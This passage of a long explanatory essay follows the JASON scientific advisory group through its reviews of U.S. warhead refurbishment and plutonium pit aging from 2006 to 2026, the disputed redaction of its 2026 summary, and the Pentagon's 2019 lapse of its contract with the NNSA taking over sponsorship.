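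The directors soon accepted a compromise. The administration asked for about $7 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2011, almost 10 percent more than the year before. Its strategy preferred refurbishment and reuse but allowed replacement of nuclear parts if the president specifically authorized it and Congress approved. Ten former directors protested that these conditions would stifle creative work. Kramer (2010) reported in *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* that Miller called the policy "workable" at a Senate hearing in July. Schwitters answered the former directors there, arguing that refurbishment and reuse offered enough scientific challenges to develop a designer's skills. He also pointed out that the program for the W76, a submarine-missile warhead, already combined all three approaches.

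### Why the advice was hard to dismiss

Access to classified information mattered most, because laboratory directors can usually answer outside critics by saying that they have not seen the data. The directors could not say this about Drell's panel or Schwitters's, which had both examined secret design information. Mello objected that the government selects what it shows the Jasons. This is a real weakness, since a panel of professors might not know what was missing. The weapons designers on the 1995 panel reduced the danger because they knew which tests had gone wrong and which records to ask for. Their presence also forced the senator who attacked the study to say that there "may have been an expert or two" on the panel.

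The public summaries gave the findings a political effect because treaty supporters, members of Congress and the laboratories all had to argue about the same few sentences, written by JASON rather than paraphrased by a sponsor. The sponsor still owned the full reports and could hint that they differed from the summaries, as the NNSA did in 2009. But it could not quietly suppress the second study, because a House committee had requested it.

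Both studies also reached presidents who were already inclined to agree with them, since Clinton wanted a test ban and Obama's administration hoped to ratify one. The 2007 review is better evidence of independence, because JASON raised doubts about a warhead that the NNSA and the Bush administration were promoting. The Jasons have also approved a program that arms-control groups disliked, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. They judged the planned changes to its nuclear package modest and prudent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *JASON on the B61 Life Extension Program*.

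In 2011, JASON completed a review of the laboratories' experiments in weapons physics, for which it had classified access. The review was not made public at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons*, the government released a redacted version about three years later, and only because the federation had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

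## Studies of how long plutonium cores last, 2006 to 2026

The refurbishment that JASON endorsed in 2009 keeps the old plutonium pits, so it can continue only while they work. The United States cannot easily replace them. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made them, closed in 1989 after the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it over contamination, and Los Alamos made only 31 more between 2007 and 2011. Nearly all the pits in service are now between 37 and 48 years old.

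Until 2006 nobody had a good estimate of how long a plutonium core, or pit, lasts. When the NNSA planned the Modern Pit Facility, a factory it never built, it assumed a lifetime of 45 to 60 years, extrapolating from 42-year-old pits. On that estimate, the oldest pits now in service would have begun to expire around 2023. Arms Control Wonk (2006) gave its "Award for Hyperbole" to an agency spokesman who had warned that, without new pits, "we could wake up and find out half our stockpile is gone to waste".

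### How plutonium damages and repairs itself

Most of a pit is plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The fraction that decays in t years is

1 − 2^(−t/24,000)

Over a century this comes to 0.0029, or about 0.3 percent, roughly one atom in 35,000 each year. Losing so little plutonium hardly matters, but the way the atoms decay damages the metal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that each decaying atom emits an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and becomes a uranium atom that recoils in the opposite direction. Together they knock about 2,000 atoms out of position, so the decay of 0.3 percent of the plutonium is enough to move every atom in the pit several times in a century.

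The metal repairs much of this damage itself. Plutonium melts at about 640°C, which is low for a metal, and even at room temperature many displaced atoms can move back into gaps in the crystal. Metallurgists call this annealing. It cannot remove the helium or turn uranium back into plutonium, and it leaves some defects behind. Scientists therefore worried about four slower kinds of change:

- Pits contain plutonium in its delta phase, a crystal structure that a little gallium holds stable. The denser alpha phase takes up nearly 20 percent less space, so a shift from one to the other could crack the metal.
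- Every decay leaves a helium atom behind, and the atoms collect in tiny bubbles that might weaken the plutonium.
- Radiation opens empty pockets in some reactor metals and makes them swell. Plutonium might do the same.
- About 0.5 percent of the alloy is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium, a poorer fuel for fission. In a 43-year-old pit, about seven-eighths of it has already gone.

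The change in composition is the easiest to calculate, because physicists know the half-lives accurately. If it were the only effect, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the weapon.

To study the other effects, the laboratories need plutonium older than any that exists, because large-scale production began only during the Second World War. They simulate it by adding plutonium-238, which has a half-life of only 88 years and decays about 270 times as fast as plutonium-239. An alloy containing 5 percent plutonium-238, for example, accumulates damage about 15 times as fast as pure plutonium-239 and reaches the equivalent of a century of aging in less than seven years.

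A spiked sample accumulates 15 years' worth of damage in one year, but annealing, in which displaced atoms move back into place, does not speed up to match. The laboratories try to compensate by keeping samples at different temperatures, because atoms move faster in warmer metal. They check the method against old pits. If a spiked sample and a real pit of the same equivalent age have similar density and strength, the spiked sample probably reproduces natural aging fairly well, at least up to the age of the oldest pit.

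### The 2006 review

Los Alamos and Livermore had to give the NNSA their estimates of pit lifetimes by 30 September 2006. As the work neared completion, the NNSA asked JASON, which had done none of the experiments, to review it. The panel had been receiving briefings since July 2004. Thirteen JASON members, including Dyson, Drell and Schwitters, wrote *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007). JASON finished the review in November 2006 but dated the unclassified version January 2007, so some writers call it the 2007 report.

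The laboratories had three kinds of evidence: records of old nuclear tests that used pits of various ages, measurements of naturally and artificially aged plutonium, and computer simulations of primaries. Some test records were accurate to between 1 and 3 percent. The panel found no sign in these records of aging that would harm a primary within a century. It also found no empty pockets in aged plutonium and had good reason not to expect any. When radiation knocks an atom loose, the atom leaves a hole and squeezes in somewhere else. In metals that swell, the squeezed-in atom expands the crystal by more than the hole shrinks it. Calculations for delta-phase plutonium gave the opposite result, so the damage should not produce the strain that opens pockets.

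A pit lasts, by the panel's definition, until the weapon's performance margin M has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty U. If aging reduces the margin by a steady amount S each year and nothing else changes, the lifetime is

T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose, with invented figures, that M₀ is 2 kilotons, U₀ is 1 kiloton and S is 0.005 kilotons a year. The pit lasts 200 years. In a second warhead with the same plutonium but a margin of only 1.1 kilotons, it lasts 20.

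Uncertainty about S shortens the estimated life of the second warhead's pit. If the laboratories know S only to within 0.005 kilotons a year, the pit lasts 10 years if they add the two uncertainties, and 19 if they combine them as independent errors. Hemley and colleagues warned of this problem for any weapon with a low margin. They concluded that aging mattered less than managing margins, which engineers can increase without changing the pit.

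The panel judged that most types of primary "have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". For the others, the laboratories had proposed clear remedies or begun to apply them. The panel was more confident than the laboratories whose work it reviewed, which had estimated a minimum of 85 years. The NNSA accepted the result but said in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability Soon* (2006) that other parts of a warhead, such as the high explosive, also age and need refurbishment.

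People who cite the 100-year figure often omit the panel's reservations. Plutonium gets stronger with age, but the laboratories had measured this by pulling samples slowly under ordinary conditions. An implosion crushes the metal very fast and at enormous pressure, and Hemley and colleagues called the relevance of the slow tests unclear. They added that the laboratories had not yet accounted for potentially larger effects that might act in the opposite direction. The figure is a minimum, so pits may last much longer, but it depends on how well scientists understand implosions, which they can no longer test in full.

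The Federation of American Scientists said the finding should greatly change plans for the stockpile but probably would not, because the government wanted a working production base whatever the condition of the pits. For about a decade this prediction looked too pessimistic. But in 2018 the NNSA adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

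### The 2019 letter

By 2012 the artificially aged plutonium samples at Livermore had reached the equivalent of 150 years without serious change. The trade newsletter Nuclear Weapons & Materials Monitor (2012) wrote of a "150-year lifetime", but this was the equivalent age of some laboratory samples, not the lifetime of any warhead. That December, in a letter that Mello (2020) quotes, Los Alamos told congressional staff that aging did not require it to make new pits for the deployed stockpile.

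The Senate appropriators responsible for funding the 2018 plan asked for a new JASON study. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018), they wanted JASON to estimate the minimum and likely lifetimes of the pits in current warheads and to assess whether engineers could reuse old pits in modified weapons. They expected an answer by March 2020.

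JASON responded with a letter of two and a half pages. NNSA (2020) told Senator Deb Fischer, who chaired the subcommittee on nuclear forces, that the request was too broad for one summer, so the agency, JASON and Senate staff had agreed that JASON would first write a letter report. A fuller study would follow only if they judged it "necessary and timely". Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022), a disarmament group in Santa Fe, noted that neither Congress nor the NNSA had told JASON to begin the fuller study.

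In the letter, dated 23 November 2019, JASON found no "impending issues for the stockpile" but was less sure of the science than it had been in 2006. Experiments had since found changes in aging plutonium, and the computer codes that predicted a weapon's performance might not be valid for such old pits. JASON also complained that the laboratories had given the subject too little priority over the previous decade. JASON was partly responsible, since its 2006 panel had written that the remaining work would probably need much less effort than before.

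JASON ended by urging the government to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", in parallel with research on aging. It argued that recreating the factories and skills would take a long time, and that even in the best case the stockpile would come to include some eighty-year-old pits. A factory that opened in 2030 and made 80 pits a year would have replaced only about 2,240 of some 4,000 by 2058, when the oldest current pits turn 80. JASON did not show that an eighty-year-old pit would be a problem, and its 2006 review implied that for most weapons it would not.

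The wording of the NNSA's question probably encouraged this advice. The agency assumed there would be new production when it asked what else it could prudently do about aging "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". JASON suggested alternatives such as adjusting the boost gas and keeping a variety of weapon types so that one fault could not disable them all. It also called for speed, which the NNSA had not requested.

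Critics found the letter thin. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that it "provides no data at all on anything", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020). Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland thought the most revealing sentence was JASON's call for a program to determine when aging would degrade a primary, because it implied that nobody yet knew. Some of the press overstated how much support the letter gave. ExchangeMonitor's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Pit Complex* (2020) connected it to the two-site plan, although JASON had named no site and no number of pits.

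The *Scientific American* opinion article *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* reported that an NNSA official blamed the missing estimate on a lack of data, not on JASON. The article also suggested that the agency might not want the answer, because if pits lasted 200 years, the whole cost of a factory would fall on the new warheads that the NNSA hoped to build, and Congress would be less likely to approve them. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and in 2021 the agency began a ten-year research plan on how long pits last.

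### The 2026 summary

Congress finally ordered the full study in the energy and water appropriations act for fiscal 2024. The Jasons worked on it in 2025. Their unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging*, is dated 25 March 2026 and has two pages of text.

JASON reported that tests before 2010 had shown no degradation relevant to weapon performance, but that "some aging effects" had appeared since, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. The first five years of the research plan had confirmed gradual changes. The main finding was that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the degradation so far did "not call into question present weapons performance".

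JASON did not give a lifetime for the pits. It expected the laboratories to update their assessments of each weapon's margins and uncertainties, according to the age of its pit, by fiscal 2030. New underground equipment in Nevada is running late, but a proposed revision of the research plan allows for the delay, so JASON thought the laboratories could still meet that date with enough support. Experiments with the new equipment will use explosives to crush plutonium without setting off a chain reaction, while an accelerator called Scorpius takes X-ray images. JASON wanted these experiments before fiscal 2030 if possible and by fiscal 2035 at the latest.

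JASON also called some statistical evaluations "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially those based on old data collected for other purposes. It wanted outside experts to review any such analysis before officials used it in important decisions. The warning suggests that somebody had already proposed such an analysis, though JASON did not identify it.

Its main recommendation has caused most of the argument. JASON wrote that the NNSA and its laboratories "must prioritize" the underground experiments, "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with any future aging problems.

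| | 2006 review | 2019 letter | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | NNSA request, to check the laboratories' estimates | Senate request, which NNSA, JASON and Senate staff narrowed | Act of Congress |
| Present stockpile | No cause for near-term concern | No impending issues | Aging slowly, with present performance not in question |
| Lifetime | More than 100 years for most primaries | No estimate | No estimate, with new assessments due by fiscal 2030 |
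| Pit production | No recommendation | Re-establish it as fast as possible | Establish capabilities that may be needed |
| Permitted readers | Anyone | Anyone | NNSA and its contractors |

JASON was consistent about the present stockpile for 20 years, but it became less certain about the distant future after 2006. Its advice on production became urgent in 2019 and then milder. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the milder wording reflects better data, different authors or a more careful question, because the unclassified summary does not explain the change.

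### Redaction and release

JASON's two earlier documents are marked as approved for public release. The 2026 summary is unclassified, but its cover limits distribution to the NNSA and its contractors, giving "critical technology" as the reason.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and Nuclear Watch New Mexico both requested the summary under FOIA. In July 2026 the NNSA sent a copy with all the text removed except the cover page, headers and page numbers. It cited Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and which the Department of Agriculture had also used for the crop study. The physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that ran counter to its program in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), published on 15 July.

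The NNSA's legal position looked weak even before the summary became public, because the agency had restricted it for containing sensitive technology but then withheld it for a different reason, as part of an internal discussion. According to the summary's first sentence, JASON did the study because Congress required it to report, which makes the summary hard to present as private advice to the NNSA. The published text contained little to protect, since it gives no measurements and does not name any warheads.

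On 7 August the NNSA released the full text except for a contact name. SRS Watch (2026), a group that monitors the Savannah River Site, credited the release to the FOIA requests and a threatened lawsuit. The reversal took about three weeks, compared with about three years for JASON's 2011 weapons-physics review.

The delay still hampered public comment on the NNSA's draft environmental impact statement for pit production. The comment period closed on 16 July. According to SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026), lawyers for groups that had sued over the environmental review asked for the JASON summary on 6 July so that they could cite it, and the agency ignored them. SRS Watch's director, Tom Clements, filed a late comment on 13 August asking the agency to respond to the summary in the final statement.

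Spaulding's suspicion is understandable but unproven. If officials were trying to hide the group's reassuring finding about the stockpile, they also hid the sentence most useful to them, JASON's recommendation to establish pit production. They may simply have applied the restriction on the cover without weighing the contents. Either explanation reflects badly on a system in which the agency that wants to build the factories also decides who can read the advice about them.

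Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reported in September that the full report was being withheld, and by 22 October the NNSA had still released only the summary. The full report probably contains design information that the agency must protect by law, so campaigners can realistically hope only for a redacted copy.

### How each side read the summary

The NNSA did not accept the campaigners' interpretation, according to Fretwell's *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released* (2026) in the South Carolina newspaper The State. The agency had made three claims about aging in its draft environmental statement, which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) quotes at length.

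The first claim was that the country needs more production capacity to reduce the risks from aging. JASON's recommendation supports this, though with the words "may be needed". The second was that many pits will need replacing in the coming years to keep the stockpile reliable. The summary does not support this, because JASON gave no date at which any pit would fail. The third was that reusing old pits cannot be the whole answer, since stored pits age too. JASON had made the same point in 2019, but it did not rule out reuse in 2026, when it twice said that better lifetime estimates should help the government schedule both reuse and production.

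In 2021, Los Alamos director Thom Mason made a better argument for the agency. He said that nobody could prove whether the 40-year-old pits would work or fail, and that the best response was to make new ones immediately. JASON found no present problem, according to its summary, which partly answers his argument. His point about prediction remains unanswered because the new assessments are still several years away.

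The Union of Concerned Scientists took the summary as confirming its 2025 report, which had argued that aging did not yet justify new pits. In the group's *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), Spaulding said JASON had found that aging "doesn't pose a risk to the integrity of the existing U.S. stockpile". This overstates JASON's finding, which covered present performance. JASON asked for ten more years of research because it could not yet predict the later effects.

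Spaulding was more careful two months later in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, written with Asplund for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). They described the arsenal as "not presently at risk" and acknowledged that JASON had repeated its advice on production, without the urgency of 2019. They also wrote that the study did not support a requirement for 80 pits a year. The study's summary does not discuss numbers, so it provides no support for that requirement and no evidence against it.

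Nuclear Watch New Mexico quoted both the reassuring finding and the recommendation on production, which some of the coverage did not. It fairly commented that "may be needed" is "hardly a ringing endorsement". But the group also claimed that the summary demonstrates "little, if any, change since 2006", although JASON wrote that aging effects had appeared after 2010 and did not repeat the 100-year figure. Judging by the unclassified letter, the group was also wrong to say that the Jasons had explicitly complained in 2019 of too little time. The NNSA gave that explanation in its covering letter, while the Jasons wrote only that a detailed assessment would need more information.

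Clements objected that Fretwell had described JASON as recommending continued plans to produce pits for weapons, when it had advised only that the government establish the capability. These are different, because a country can build a factory and run it slowly. But Clements was wrong to write that JASON had not made pit production a priority, because the words "must prioritize" apply to the production capabilities as well as to the experiments.

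Much of the disagreement is about the size and purpose of the arsenal, which JASON did not address. Federal law requires the NNSA to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. When critics questioned the need for this in 2020, the agency replied that their argument was "not consistent with federal law". Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, explained that the number comes from dividing 4,000 pits by 50 years. This schedule already relies on pits lasting about a century, since production from 2030 to 2080 would replace the stockpile as it reached that age. Proof that pits last 100 years would therefore not lower the target. If they lasted at least 150 years, the government could start 50 years later, though it would have to maintain the necessary skills until then. Von Hippel himself objected that fewer than 2,000 of the pits were deployed.

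The campaigners' strongest evidence that production is for new weapons comes from the NNSA's own plans. In 2020 the agency intended to use the first pits from both sites in the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles that needs new pits however well the old ones are aging. In the draft environmental statement, the agency considered making as many as 205 pits a year, which aging alone could hardly justify.

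The NNSA is also unlikely to wait for better data. On 11 February 2026, six weeks before the date on JASON's summary, David Beck, the agency's head of defense programs, called for changes at Los Alamos that would allow it to produce 100 pits and then sustain at least 60 a year (Horwath, 2026, *Federal memo urges increased plutonium pit production at LANL*). Officials have said Los Alamos could make the 100 by 2028, two years before the laboratories are due to report how long the old pits will last.

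## How the Pentagon ended the contract in 2019

JASON was nearly unable to write its plutonium letter of November 2019. That spring the Pentagon let the umbrella contract lapse, and for several weeks the group had no money for its summer session. The NNSA wanted the plutonium study and was ready to pay for it, but the agency depended on a contract that the Pentagon's Research and Engineering office controlled.

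### The letter of 28 March

The five-year umbrella contract ended on 31 March 2019. An unnamed official told Aftergood that the Pentagon had started work on a successor in November 2018. The new contract would have had essentially the same structure. The Pentagon invited bids, MITRE submitted a proposal, and officials planned to announce the winner in mid-March.

Sharon Hilton was the contracting officer at Washington Headquarters Services, which handles purchasing for the Pentagon's central offices. Hilton (2019), in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, told MITRE that the Pentagon would not award the new contract to anyone. She signed the letter electronically at 5:01 p.m. on Thursday 28 March, leaving one working day before the old contract expired on Sunday.

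Hilton explained that the Research and Engineering office had expected to need several studies but now needed only one, so a new umbrella contract did "not make economic sense at this time". That study was on electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radars and radios and protecting one's own.

She also refused to extend the program management task order, which paid MITRE to run JASON's meetings and oversee all its studies. The electronic warfare study would have to include its own management costs. She expected the study to take place around Washington rather than in La Jolla, although JASON's charter lets the members vote on the city. She wrote that the government did not intend to cancel the spring meeting, but that the decision would affect its agenda and purpose.

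The 30 April date comes from the program management order, which expired that day. Hilton did not mention the date or tell MITRE to disband the group. Mecklin (2019), in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?*, repeated a report in Science that the Pentagon had told MITRE to "close up shop by April 30". MITRE also read the letter as an instruction to stop, saying in a statement to Gizmodo that "as instructed by the letter MITRE is ceasing our support of the JASON program" (*Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics*).

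Accounts differ on the contract for the single study. The official Aftergood cited described the study as a contract separate from the umbrella structure. But Hilton described it as a task order and enclosed an amendment to extend the old umbrella contract's ordering period. The amendment needed both MITRE's and the government's signatures. The Pentagon later said the old contract had expired at the end of March, so the extension probably never took effect.

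MITRE had bid to continue the contract, and Hilton thanked it for the time and resources it had spent on the proposal. Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* (2019) wrongly blamed MITRE, reporting that it had "allowed" the contract to expire.

### The hearing of 9 April

The decision stayed out of the news for 12 days. Representative Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, then raised it at a budget hearing. Accounts disagree about the date of the hearing, but the House Armed Services Committee's notice, *FY20 Priorities for Atomic Energy Defense, Nonproliferation, Safety, and Environmental Management* (2019), gives 9 April. *Science* reported the cancellation at about the same time.

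Cooper was questioning Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the NNSA. According to the House transcript, she praised two recent JASON studies, one of them on tritium. Cooper then asked whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the group's contract. She replied that she understood the Pentagon to be "doing something with their contract". When Cooper asked whether that was a euphemism for termination, she said she had not looked into it herself but had asked her staff to, because the NNSA had studies under way with JASON.

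Her answer is evidence that the Pentagon had consulted little with JASON's other customers. The NNSA was one of the largest, yet nine days after the umbrella contract expired, its administrator was still not certain what had happened. The Pentagon may have informed someone below her, but nobody had warned her that her agency's studies were at risk.

### Why every agency lost its studies

Without the umbrella contract, agencies could not order new JASON studies, even if they had money set aside for them. The program management order ended a month later. It had paid for the staff and meetings that every study needed, so its end also threatened the studies that agencies had already ordered.

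The studies also shared their fixed costs. *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract* (Leone, 2019) reported that MITRE earned about $6 million from the JASON contract in fiscal 2017, from all agencies, including the Pentagon. In Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, a person who knew the program said JASON was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on one. At that rate, a study cost between $400,000 and $600,000, including its share of the overhead. The customer for a single study would have had to pay for clearances, secure space and administrative staff that a dozen customers had previously shared.

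JASON could not sign a contract itself, and MITRE had little reason to keep the group going with its own money. The contract brought in less than half a percent of MITRE's revenue, which was more than $1.5 billion that year and came mostly from running FFRDCs.

Another agency could sign its own contract with MITRE, but that would take time, and JASON was already preparing for its summer session. A smaller customer such as the Census Bureau, which might want one study every few years, was unlikely to set up a contract for the whole group.

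Ellen Williams, JASON's vice chair, told Science that there had been "indication of intent at high levels" of the government to extend the contract for a year. No extension had arrived by 24 April, when Science published her comments. One member said the spring meeting had lost its funding for refreshments. Williams warned that the group might effectively disband soon after that meeting and would find it hard to recover.

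### The Pentagon's denial

The Pentagon disputed Cooper's description. Its spokeswoman, Heather Babb, told Defense One that the Research and Engineering office "has not terminated its contract with the MITRE Corporation for JASON studies". She later added that the program management order would expire on 30 April, leaving the office with no active contract with MITRE for JASON.

Her first statement was narrowly correct. Terminating a contract means ending it early, and the Pentagon had let this one expire and cancelled its replacement. The effect on the other agencies was the same as if it had terminated the contract.

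Babb also said the department remained committed to independent technical advice. Defense News understood her to mean that the Pentagon would use one-off contracts with JASON in future, and noted that other contractors could bid for such work. Under that arrangement, JASON would have had to compete for each Pentagon study against organizations with permanent staff.

The electronic warfare study does not seem to have gone ahead that year. It is not on the Federation of American Scientists' (2019) December list of the year's JASON studies, though a classified study might not appear there.

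### Economy and changed needs

The official explanation was that the office needed only one study, which did not justify an umbrella contract. This was reasonable only for that office, because a standing contract with its own management staff makes little sense for a single report. The other agencies still wanted studies, and ending the shared arrangement made each of those more expensive. The NNSA later agreed to pay $5 million for three studies, or about $1.7 million each, roughly three or four times the earlier average. The comparison is rough, because the studies may have differed in size and the contract had to cover the cost of restarting the program.

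Ending the contract also saved the Pentagon very little. All of JASON's work for every agency cost about $6 million a year, and the Pentagon paid only part of that. It was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering, $9 billion more than the year before, so the savings were less than about 0.006 percent of the request.

In a letter of 3 May to Patrick Shanahan, the acting secretary of defense, Foster (2019) and 27 colleagues in Congress asked why the Pentagon had cancelled the contract. They also asked for evidence that single contracts would cost less, work more efficiently and produce better reports than the existing arrangement. According to *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019), most of the signatories were Democrats, but they included Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican whose district contains a nuclear weapons plant. They did not set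 a deadline for an answer.

Hilton wrote that the requirement had changed, and Babb repeated it, but neither explained why the office now needed only one study. The Pentagon had been seeking bids for several studies since November. Michael Griffin had been the under secretary for research and engineering since early 2018, so a change of leadership cannot account for the difference. The Pentagon's technical problems had not become simpler either. It was beginning ambitious research on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles, subjects on which, according to Aftergood, JASON had expertise.

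Foster and his colleagues described the electronic warfare assessment, like the plutonium study, as one that Congress had mandated. If so, the only study the office still needed was one it was required to obtain, and the letter of 28 March would mean that the office wanted no JASON studies of its own choosing.

### Griffin's opinion of JASON

According to government officials cited by Inside Defense, Griffin, an engineer who had previously run NASA, ended the contract because he felt JASON was no longer worth funding. He argued that the Pentagon would do better to get independent technical analysis elsewhere.

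This is the best-supported account, though it comes from officials the newsletter did not name. It explains why the number of studies fell so suddenly and why the office kept only the electronic warfare study. Science also reported that Griffin was probably behind the decision, and in December 2020 FAS wrote that he had "abruptly refused to renew" his office's sponsorship. His reasons are harder to establish. When Aftergood asked about the cancellation, the Research and Engineering office refused to discuss it at all.

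Some people outside that office also doubted JASON's value. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, told Defense News that cutting the government off from cleared scientists was a problem, but she wanted to know who had commissioned the studies, whether they had been useful, and whether policymakers could understand them. She said the government has dozens of advisory bodies whose usefulness and cost vary widely.

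A former intelligence official was harsher. The official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade of intelligence work and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". One study is poor evidence about the quality of hundreds, but the official's experience suggests that JASON's reports had limited reach within the intelligence agencies, even though those agencies were among its regular customers.

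JASON could not easily answer these doubts, because it does not track what happens to its advice and its sponsors hold most of the reports. The Pentagon could have found out more easily by asking the offices that had ordered studies over the previous five years what they had done with them. Neither Hilton nor Babb mentioned such a review, which would have given Babb a stronger defense than saving money.

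### The suspicion of retaliation

Aftergood suggested a less innocent motive, telling NPR that the Jasons had been "offering the opposite of cheerleading" and that the Pentagon had decided that "maybe they didn't want to pay for that any longer". Many scientists shared his suspicion. Gizmodo presented the cancellation as part of a wider campaign by the Trump administration against independent scientists in government.

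There is no known direct evidence of retaliation. Aftergood said "maybe" and did not name a report that had angered anyone, and the officials who spoke to Inside Defense said that Griffin thought JASON was poor value, not that it was too critical. The circumstantial evidence is that the Pentagon acted at the last moment, the responsible office would not explain why, and some defense officials had long considered the Jasons politically unreliable. Steve Lukasik, who ran DARPA in the 1970s, once called them "peaceniks", but he was talking about the Vietnam War.

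Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon did not end the contract out of resentment at JASON's advice. The NNSA, which rescued JASON, had more reason than most agencies to resent that advice, since the Jasons had questioned its replacement warhead in 2007 and undermined the case for it again in 2009. Gordon-Hagerty was also a Trump appointee, so general hostility to scientific advice in the administration cannot be the whole explanation. The former intelligence official thought people were tempted to see "some nefarious intent" in everything the administration did, and saw none here.

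Outsiders cannot rule out retaliation either, because they cannot read the reports most likely to have caused it. In May 2019, DARPA rejected an appeal for the release of *Counterspace*, an unclassified JASON report from 2016. According to the Federation of American Scientists, DARPA argued that the report was deliberative and contained information covered by arms export rules. The refusal does not show that the report was unwelcome, and the public cannot read it to judge.

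In the same article, the federation suggested that the Research and Engineering office might be merely "indifferent to or uninterested in" JASON's work. If so, it added, forcing the office to remain JASON's sponsor would be pointless. Indifference fits the known facts better than anger. An office trying to punish its critics could have looked for another contractor at once, and would have had little reason to offer them a study on electronic warfare, even one that Congress required.

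JASON was more vulnerable to a sponsor's loss of interest than to a sponsor's anger. In 2002 DARPA made a demand that the group could refuse, and Rush Holt could defend the principle at stake in his letter to the House committees. In 2019 the Pentagon demanded nothing. JASON's right to choose its members and its freedom to give unwelcome answers did not protect it, because the office could stop ordering studies without objecting to either.

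### The NNSA takes over

Gordon-Hagerty's staff found a solution in about two weeks. On 25 April, five days before the program management order ran out, the NNSA published a notice that it intended to hire MITRE without a competition to handle JASON's management and logistics until 31 January 2020. "NNSA cannot afford a contractual gap in the services MITRE provides," its spokesman, Gregory Wolf, told Defense News (2019).

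The NNSA was planning three studies with JASON:

- the cybersecurity of operating equipment;
- the detection of nuclear explosions, which the agency later described as high-altitude nuclear detection;
- the aging of plutonium, which the Senate had requested.

The NNSA signed the contract on 6 June, which still left a gap of 37 days after the Pentagon's last order expired. The first task order took effect on 25 June, after a normal summer session would have begun. When the NNSA published its notice in April, it was unclear how MITRE would pay for the group in the meantime. The members of Congress who wrote to Shanahan on 3 May nevertheless thanked the agency for allowing the year's studies to go ahead as planned.

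The NNSA's first contract for JASON was worth $5 million over eight months and, unlike the Pentagon's, applied only to the NNSA, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Defense News had expected it to copy the old umbrella arrangement.

Both were partly right. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* reproduces federal award data that list the agreement as an indefinite-delivery contract, the same type as the Pentagon's, with three task orders under it. But the NNSA placed it for its own needs. A few other agencies still got JASON's advice that year. The Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, received a study of biological threats, and the National Science Foundation received one on protecting university research from foreign interference. They may have paid through the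 NNSA, since federal agencies can buy services for one another.

The NNSA had committed to sponsoring JASON for only nine months. In April it said it would use the months until January for "market research" on how to obtain scientific advice in the long term. By early May it had not started this research, and a spokesperson would not rule out dropping JASON afterward.

The NNSA renewed the JASON contract for another year, ExchangeMonitor reported on 17 January 2020, two weeks before it was due to expire. In February the agency announced that it would issue a new task order once it had settled the number of studies, probably in March or April. By February it estimated that the whole contract would be worth $13 million, according to Defense Daily (2020), which put JASON's membership at roughly 70.

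The final sum was slightly lower, at $12 million. Federal Compass lists orders of $8.2 million and $1.9 million from the summer of 2019 and another of $1.9 million that took effect on 19 June 2020, about two months later than planned. The contract was due to end on 30 March 2021. The order amounts may include money that the NNSA added to the first two orders after January 2020, so they do not show how much JASON cost in either year.

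NNSA funding kept JASON operating, but the group still depended on one agency's contract, and that agency was now also the one whose weapons programs it reviewed most often. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, had already directed the Pentagon to take JASON back through its Acquisition and Sustainment office.

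## The law that protects JASON and the 2026 contract renewal

The House of Representatives wrote the provision that returned JASON to the Pentagon, and the Senate's version of the defense bill did not mention the group. According to U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), the House had proposed a contract, and negotiators from the two houses settled on a looser word, "arrangement". In the resulting section 222 of the act, subsection (a) directs the secretary of defense to use JASON, and subsection (b) sets the rules for doing so.

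### What section 222 requires

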